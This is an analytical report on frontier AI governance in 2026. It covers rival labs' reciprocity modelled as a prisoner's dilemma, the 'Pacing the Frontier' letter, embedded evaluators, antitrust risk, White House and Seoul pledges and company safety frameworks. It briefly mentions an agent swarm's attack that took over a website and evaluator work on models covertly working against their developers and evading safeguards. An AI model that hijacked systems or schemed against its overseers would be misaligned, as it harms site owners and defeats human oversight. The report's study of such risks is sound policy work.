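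In August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would fit that description. However, the wording wouldn't by itself require companies to report such conduct, and it might not cover an agent that took over a website without accessing any confidential information.

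## Norms of reciprocity between rival developers

None of the three state laws limits how fast a developer may improve its models. If one company slows down to do more safety work, its competitors can slow down too or take advantage. Since the summer of 2026, some of these companies' leaders have argued that the companies should slow down together. For now, little except a norm of reciprocity could hold them to it.

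In *The Norm of Reciprocity* (1960), Gouldner argued that the norm minimally requires people to help, and not injure, those who have helped them. Between developers, help might simply mean not exploiting a competitor's caution. If Anthropic spent an extra month testing a model, expecting OpenAI to take similar care, and OpenAI used the month to overtake it, OpenAI would have broken the norm without breaking any agreement.

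A norm of reciprocity differs from a contract, which would let Anthropic sue a rival that broke it, and from a public pledge, which a company might have to keep whatever its rivals did. Imitation is harder to distinguish from reciprocity. A company that copies a rival's safety test because the test is useful would keep using it if the rival stopped, whereas a company following a norm of reciprocity would feel entitled to stop too.

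In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "race to the top" that is closer to imitation than to reciprocity. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The pressure comes from the job market, so it would work even if no developer cared about returning a rival's restraint. However, Amodei is describing his own strategy, and other companies might remember these episodes differently.

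### When restraint pays without a court

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the standard model of this situation, in which two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. A company receives *T* if it races while the other holds back, *R* if both hold back and *P* if both race. *T* is larger than *R*, *R* is larger than *P*, and a company does worst if it holds back alone. Each company therefore gains by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

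If two rival developers play only once, both race. The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) how this can change when the same players meet repeatedly. The result depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is the value, between 0 and 1, of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It is low if a company is impatient or if there may be no next round.

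Suppose each company holds back until the other races, and from then on races forever. Permanent restraint is worth *R / (1 − δ)*. Racing brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T + δP / (1 − δ)*. Restraint is at least as good when

*δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)*

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the values Axelrod used, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A company that values the next round at least half as much as the present one does at least as well by holding back, even without a court to enforce restraint.

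Permanent retaliation is a harsh policy. Tit for tat is more forgiving: it holds back in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It won both of the tournaments Axelrod held between computer programs submitted by researchers. Because tit for tat forgives, an opponent can alternate between racing and holding back. Deterring this alternation requires a discount factor of at least 2/3 if a developer that holds back while its rival races gets a payoff of 0.

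Mutual racing is also stable, because a company that expects its rival to race in every round gains nothing by holding back alone. We can therefore use the formula to work out when restraint can last, but not whether companies will begin to hold back.

### Secrecy, numbers and a decisive prize

The threshold of 0.5 assumes that a company notices within one round that its rival is racing. If the rival can hide it for *m* rounds, it collects *T* in each of them before retaliation begins, and the condition becomes

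*δᵐ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)*

If racing stays hidden for four rounds, *δ* must be at least 0.84, since 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5. AI companies have plenty of opportunity to hide what they are doing. Competitors can see a new model when it comes out, but not the training runs behind it or how much research the company has handed to its own AI systems.

Universal restraint becomes less likely as the number of rivals grows. If each of four competitors has a 90 percent chance of holding back, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four do so is only 66 percent. Retaliation can also hurt developers that followed the norm, as it can with treaties. Some rivals may never have accepted the norm. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* dismissed the American proposal for a slowdown as an attempt to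 curb China's AI development.

The norm is weakest when one company might win outright. If racing alone could bring a decisive lead worth 20 instead of 5, the discount factor needed to sustain restraint rises from 0.5 to 17/19, or about 0.89. A decisive lead also removes the later rounds in which rivals could retaliate. If there is a 20 percent chance in each round that the contest ends, even a perfectly patient company has a discount factor of only 0.8. With the lower payoff of 5, that is enough to sustain restraint when rivals notice racing at once, but not when it stays hidden for four rounds. If everyone knows which round will be the last, both companies race in every round. Nobody can punish racing in the last round, so both race then, which leaves nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

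### "Pacing the Frontier" and the promises that followed

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including Amodei, published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't call for a pause. They argued that no company or country can slow AI development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

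The employees' open letter did not commit any employer to anything, but it showed managers that many staff at rival companies would welcome restraint. OpenAI supported the letter as a company, but said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued on 12 September that the time had come. He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, which could outrun people's ability to control them, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

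1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan.

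The exchange over evaluators resembles the opening of tit for tat, in that Anthropic moved first and OpenAI promised to do the same. The exchange could also help with a later slowdown, since Amodei regards evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace. In the model, an evaluator who exposes racing after one round instead of four lowers the discount factor required for cooperation from 0.84 to 0.5, but only if the rivals learn what the evaluator has found.

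### What the companies had done by December 2026

Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, but cannot see user data, legal material or details of model architecture. It adds that Anthropic cannot forbid publication but can ask METR to black out information in categories fixed in advance.

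Six people is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, contrasts it with the teams of resident examiners that supervise large banks, a comparison Anthropic had invited. He expects METR to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents.

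Anthropic also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories said that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture's fee may meet the second condition, but a firm that hopes to renew a contract that large has a reason to stay on good terms with its client.

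OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo will publish two reports, from which OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

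The post welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that a pilot with selected access falls short of what Altman had promised. That seems right, because an employee doesn't usually have to leave after four months, and OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of company pledges from late September, without mentioning Altman's earlier promise. By 2 December the same blogger had concluded, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), that Anthropic wasn't providing full employee-like access either, because both companies have intellectual property to protect.

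Google, xAI and Meta did less in public. Hassabis and Musk had expressed support, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed in mid-September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories credited Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella with calling for embedded evaluators. They listed no one from Meta, although Meta employees had signed the July letter.

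There is less sign of an actual slowdown. In November METR published an analysis, separate from the embedded programme, of Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This gives a competitor no reason to think that Anthropic had slowed down, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored Amodei's call, because most of that year came before his essay. OpenAI did pause some training in the summer, but in response to its own agents' attack rather than a rival's restraint.

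### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, whatever their justification. They judge other agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to slow down AI development looks much like a restriction of output, since customers would wait longer for better models.

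An agreement between rival developers to slow down may violate antitrust law even if their motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers could try to distinguish their case by agreeing only on particular tests before release, but this would be hard to do with a general promise to improve their products more slowly. Holland & Knight considers it legally much safer for companies to invest jointly in safety research while each decides its own timetable.

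Six days later, on 18 September, four consumers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI), but not Meta. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they sought triple damages. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs had no leaked emails and relied almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

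Reciprocity works best when each company says plainly what it will do and what it expects in return, but such statements are also the evidence an antitrust plaintiff needs to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a claim must include facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour by competitors. A developer may therefore slow down on its own and see whether others follow. Tit for tat doesn't require a conversation. In Axelrod's best-known example, First World War soldiers who faced each other across the trenches for weeks learned not to shoot, although their generals would never have allowed them to negotiate.

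Amodei wanted more certainty and asked for government mediation or a narrow waiver, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The officials whose support they would need were sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered the companies a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

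Kanter's reply is convincing for warnings about security flaws. In 2014 the two agencies stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Woodward mentioned that statement as a possible template. The statement doesn't cover the agreements a slowdown would need, about when to release a model or how much to spend on training.

The Justice Department has reportedly considered new guidance on AI safety. It can already issue a business review letter, which states in advance whether the department intends to challenge a company's plan. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, most of the Chamber's panel of competition experts opposed an antitrust exemption but would have welcomed guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance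 can set out what the agencies will do, but it cannot stop consumers from suing, and a court would be free to disagree with it.

Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, and The American Conservative's article predicts a cartel that would protect Anthropic from newer firms. But a cartel would be unlikely to slow down only the leading companies, because smaller ones could then catch up. The suspicion would be much more reasonable if the leaders could also write rules for everyone else.

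Legislation would avoid part of the problem, because companies that obey the same legal speed limit don't need an agreement with each other. In his September essay, Amodei calls regulation the most effective way to pace development because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. In his November essay, he proposes a law with speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies already lobby together for federal rules to cover Meta and xAI. American competition law generally permits rivals to lobby jointly.

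### "We will if they will"

Even if the law allowed every company to promise to slow down once the others do, they could all keep that promise without slowing down, and each could blame the rest. Some safety frameworks contain a similar condition, which lets a company relax its precautions if a competitor has gone ahead without them.

The usual defence of promises that depend on what rivals do is that competition makes any other kind impractical. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to a less careful rival, and the field may move just as fast. Amodei makes this case, arguing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Nobody should expect a company to keep an unconditional promise if doing so would ruin it.

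The strength of this defence depends on how much a company loses by going first. With Axelrod's payoffs, a company that holds back alone for one round loses 1 point, because it receives 0 instead of 1. If its rival then joins in, it gains 2 points in every later round, and at a discount factor of 0.84 those gains are worth 10.5 points today. Going first is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a 10 percent chance that the rival will respond. But if falling behind for one round were a disaster, with a payoff of −20, going first would lose the company 21 points and would be a mistake even if the rival were certain to respond.

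Admitting a few evaluators burdens a company far less than a general slowdown would, and Anthropic didn't need a promise from OpenAI before doing it. A company therefore can't use the difficulty of a general slowdown to excuse itself from easier precautions. The excuse is stronger for more demanding steps, but companies could make those easier by dividing them up. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling recommended that parties who don't trust each other split a large exchange into small parts, so that neither risks much at any one time. One developer might delay a release by two weeks and extend the delay only if a rival did something similar.

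Gouldner thought the norm could help people take such first steps, because someone who expects something in return is less afraid to give first. But the first company must be able to see whether the other has reciprocated. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to tell whether each has slowed down. It would have to be careful how it told the companies, since passing one's confidential plans to the other could look like an agreement that competition law forbids. Published reports are safer, but Anthropic regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and a rival would need at least some of it to judge whether Anthropic had slowed down.

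## Pledges made to governments and how far they were kept

The pledges that AI companies have made to governments do not depend on what their rivals do. Each signatory promised to take certain steps itself, so outsiders can ask whether it took them. By contrast, a company that promises to slow down if its rivals do can blame them when it does not slow down.

| Pledge | Who signed | Main promises |
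|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Eight steps, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf | To publish a safety framework before the next AI summit and to withhold models whose risks they cannot keep below their own limits |
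| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Four layers of controls and audits |

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part each time. In 2023 they, Amazon, Microsoft and the start-up Inflection promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming). They also agreed to share information about risks, secure unreleased model weights, reward people who report flaws, and mark AI-generated audio and images. The remaining commitments concerned public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change.

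The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, so the promises would never have applied to any model from a company that always trailed the leader. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

The 2026 accord is only a page long, apart from the signatures. Infosecurity Magazine lists those who signed alongside President Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Their companies agreed to four layers of control:

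1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

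Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review explains that the accord has no legal force, sets no penalty and assigns no agency to supervise it. It also doesn't name an auditor, state who would qualify as one or require companies to publish audit results.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, was the first comprehensive check of the 2023 promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text. The indicators included whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats and whether it reported its models' limitations.

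A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it did what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53 percent (52 percent in the abstract of the published version). OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 percent. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13 percent. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI led Anthropic by a single indicator. Small gaps between companies mean little, because the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of judgements.

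The companies did worst at securing model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 at zero. The paper's text counts the data company Palantir among the zeros, but the detailed score table gives it all three points, which would raise the average to 23 percent. Meta's zero is less surprising because it was then giving away the weights of its main models, though it had still promised to protect unreleased ones.

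Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and her colleagues attribute to market forces. Companies scored well where disclosure helped them sell products and badly on security, which costs money and attracts few customers. One would expect this pattern if the pledge itself had little effect. But companies may also have scored badly on security for an innocent reason, because describing in detail how they guard their model weights would help thieves.

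### What a score from public documents can show

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate company document. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, so some may have kept promises for which they got no credit.

A point for a commitment does not show that a company carried it out well. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a mid-2024 article, reports that OpenAI's reward scheme for people who found flaws excluded problems with its models. Wang and her colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment at the end of that year. OpenAI may have widened the scheme by then, or the two assessments may have used different standards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in the article, thought the commitment's wording was so vague that even a scheme with many exclusions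 arguably complied.

OpenAI also received every available point for red-teaming, but the yes-or-no indicators used for scoring don't measure how long testing lasted. The same article repeats a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, in one week.

Many companies received points for marking AI-generated audio and images because they had no audio or image models, and so had nothing to mark. A company could collect up to four points in this way, as many as Apple earned on all 30 indicators. The average score for marking was 92 percent across all the companies, but 84 percent among the eight that made such models. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did other things that undermined them. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations,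 although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scores give little evidence of whether the pledge changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their documents, and Wang and her colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the high scorers may have signed because they were already doing much of what the White House wanted. The researchers recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a pledge, partly to show what they changed because of it.

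### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise was easier to check because each signatory had agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025.

METR's 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published frameworks. By that count, ten of the original 16 signatories kept their promise: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. These include all the largest American developers. The other six signatories are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese developer Zhipu. A broader definition of a framework might add one or two of them.

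The dates suggest that the pledge had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge required nothing new of them. Naver published one a few weeks afterwards. The other six, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. They might have written frameworks eventually without the pledge, but it probably determined at least when they published, since six companies in three countries are unlikely to have finished in the same month by coincidence.

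It was less effective at getting companies to finish the documents. xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models, then took about six months to deliver the revised version it had promised within three. A company can also publish a framework on time and weaken it later, as the Future of Life Institute has warned. The Seoul text did little to prevent this, because each company chose for itself the level of risk at which it would withhold a model.

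### Who has appointed an auditor?

The 2026 accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. That wording allows the committee to meet late. The accord is still nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

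At least two signatories had chosen outside evaluators before those dates were set. Anthropic mentioned the accord in October when it named METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and OpenAI presented its four November agreements as fulfilling it. OpenAI's board already had a safety and security committee, formed in 2024, so the company could satisfy the accord's fourth layer by giving that committee another task.

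Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could fulfil the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour, because the accord doesn't define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might assess controls that it had helped to design. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited audits of AI systems and would gain from stricter requirements, but the omissions are plain from the accord's text.

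Anthropic has proposed its own definition of an independent evaluator, which is one that holds no equity in the company it assesses and does not depend on it financially. Accenture probably meets the second condition, since its fee of roughly $200 million a year is well under 1 percent of its revenue. But Accenture has also had a partnership with Anthropic since 2025 to help other businesses adopt its models, and that part of Accenture's business would suffer if the models became known as unsafe. Anthropic's definition could miss this conflict because it covers only ownership and financial dependence.

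Despite its gaps, the accord could bring outside auditors into companies a year before the Illinois audits begin. It also calls for auditors to check whether a company's controls work, which is more useful than only checking whether the company follows its own standards, provided the auditors have enough access.

### What happened in the chemical and nuclear industries

Two older industries made similar promises after disasters. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety principles that every member had to accept. In the program's early years, the association did not send in outside inspectors or expel members that fell short.

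In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme by tracking several thousand American facilities from 1987 to 1996 through a public register of toxic releases. They compared each facility's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those expected from a plant of the same size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Its members then improved no faster than other chemical companies, and by some measures they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

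The nuclear industry had better results. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, America's nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* describes how the institute put pressure on its members. Teams that included staff from other utilities inspected each plant, and chief executives learned at a closed annual meeting how their plants compared with everyone else's. Poor ratings could also raise a utility's insurance costs. Rees found that the institute had contributed a great deal to safer operation.

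Peer pressure achieved this with help from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticism to the utility's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. The institute supplied detailed knowledge of the plant, but its criticism had much more effect once the regulator had acted.

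The AI pledges of 2023 and 2024 resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in its early years. They are weaker in one respect, because chemical companies had to report their progress to their association. But the worst polluters were especially likely to belong to Responsible Care, whereas the first AI companies to sign in 2023 later scored best. This makes it less likely that the AI companies signed cynically, but the lack of sanctions remains a problem.

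King and Lenox also had data that nobody has for AI. Congress had required factories to report their toxic releases, so the researchers could measure what members did rather than rely on how members described themselves. They could also compare members with the many chemical companies outside the programme. Nearly every leading American AI developer has signed some pledge, so there are few non-signatories to compare them with.

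The accord moves some way towards the nuclear model by adding outside evaluators and involving the board. Responsible Care took a similar step in the 2000s, when the association began requiring certification by independent auditors. But under the accord each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and does not have to show rivals the findings. To copy the nuclear institute, Anthropic would have to let engineers from Google and OpenAI inspect its safeguards, and the leaders of those companies would then tell it how it ranked.

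That seems unlikely to work. Nuclear utilities mostly had local monopolies, so they lost little by helping one another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. The utilities also knew that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, which is the situation Rees's title describes. AI companies share that danger to some extent, as the reaction to the Hugging Face attack showed. But unlike the utilities, they have no federal regulator in the United States with the power to shut them down.

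### Do pledges forestall law or prepare it?

Critics of pledges suspect that companies make them to avoid legislation. A pledge can benefit a company financially even if it contains nothing new. For example, if a statute would cost a developer 200 million dollars and has a 30 percent chance of passing, a pledge that reduces the chance to 20 percent saves the developer an expected 20 million dollars, and may require little more than attending an event at the White House.

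The circumstances of the 2026 accord fit this suspicion. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation. In June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would scrutinise frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction, towards what Trump called "self-policing", as demands for regulation grew.

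None of this proves that the accord prevented a law. Trump had resisted new safety rules before the companies signed, and Congress might well have passed nothing anyway. A pledge can still help a government that doesn't want to legislate, because officials can point to it when voters ask what they are doing.

A vague pledge may also expose companies to more risk than they expect. The Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation and praises the accord's flexibility, worries that nobody has said who decides whether a company's controls are "robust" or what the government may do if they aren't. Officials with other powers over a company, such as export controls, could use a supposed breach to justify punishing it. A clear statute would at least limit what they could demand.

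Defenders of pledges reply that pledges let governments try out rules before making them compulsory. Three months after the 2023 commitments, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that built on them, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The order required developers to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later used in SB 53. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the companies' commitments, which remained in place with no one to enforce them.

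The Seoul pledge offers better support for those who defend voluntary pledges. When California's legislature made safety frameworks compulsory in SB 53, it cited developers' existing practice. If the state had had to invent the requirement, it would have faced stronger claims that the requirement was unworkable. The Seoul pledge therefore seems to have made it easier to pass a law that companies might otherwise have defeated.

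Yet SB 53 also inherited the pledge's main weakness, because each company still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. Companies that draft a voluntary standard can influence what a later legislature regards as normal. The Cato Institute notes that the accord gives newer and smaller companies no say in rules that may eventually govern them. The accord also does not bind a new developer that declines to sign, which is one reason even a successful pledge may need a statute behind it.

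The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress would fill the largest gaps in the pledge if it did so and added a definition of independence, a duty to publish audit results and a penalty. But copying the four layers unchanged and using them to displace state law could leave weaker rules than exist now, because California already requires companies to publish a safety framework and report incidents, and the accord requires neither.

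## Companies' own safety policies and their freedom to rewrite them

An auditor who checks a developer's controls, as the White House accord envisages, needs a standard to check them against. For most frontier developers, the most detailed standard is the company's own safety framework. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies have since rewritten their frameworks, and each has given itself more freedom to proceed when its rivals are careless.

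### How a safety framework works

Most promises in a safety framework take effect only once a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. Such a promise needs a capability threshold, a test for whether a model has reached it, a required safeguard, someone to decide whether the safeguard is good enough, and a rule for changing the promise.

The table compares version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The trust in the right-hand column is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management.

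| Part | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Help with known or with novel chemical and biological weapons, opportunities for serious sabotage, and automated research |
| Test | Automated tests, with deeper studies where needed | Tests and other evidence, reported every three to six months |
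| Required safeguard | Before release at High; during development as well at Critical | A plan for Anthropic itself, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| Decision-maker | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the trust must also approve some decisions |
| Revision rule | An internal group advises and the chief executive or a delegate decides | The chief executive and the officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust |

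In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's staff run the tests and send the results to a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. The group can only make recommendations, and under the framework it cannot hold up a decision by refusing to take part.

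OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires throughout that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no figure for how small the risk must be. A company can satisfy a standard this vague without rewriting it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" for reasons like this.

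### Why the best promise to make may not be the best to keep

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained how a policy can be the best one to announce but not the best one to follow later. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of their examples, the government doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams to protect houses there. If people believe this, they build elsewhere and nobody needs a dam. But if people do build there, the government does better to protect their houses, and people who foresee this build on the flood plain anyway.

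The same thing can happen to a company that promises to delay dangerous models. In the earlier illustration, a delay costs a developer $50 million and rewriting its policy costs $10 million. Suppose the promise earns the company $20 million worth of trust from customers and recruits, and there is a one-in-five chance it will ever have to delay a model. Keeping the promise then costs $10 million on average, so the promise is worth making. But if the company does have to delay a model, it will already have the $20 million benefit, and it will rewrite the policy because that costs $40 million less than the delay.

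Customers and recruits who can work this out won't reward the promise. If rewriting the policy cost 60 million dollars, they could believe the promise, and the company would be 10 million dollars better off on average than if it had promised nothing. So a company can have a selfish reason to make its policy harder to change.

The government in the flood-plain story knew from the start what it would want to do once the houses were built. A company that revises its policy because it has learned that a test doesn't work is instead acting on new information, and frameworks written in 2023 were bound to contain mistakes of that sort. For any revision, it therefore helps to ask whether the company could have foreseen the reason when it made the promise.

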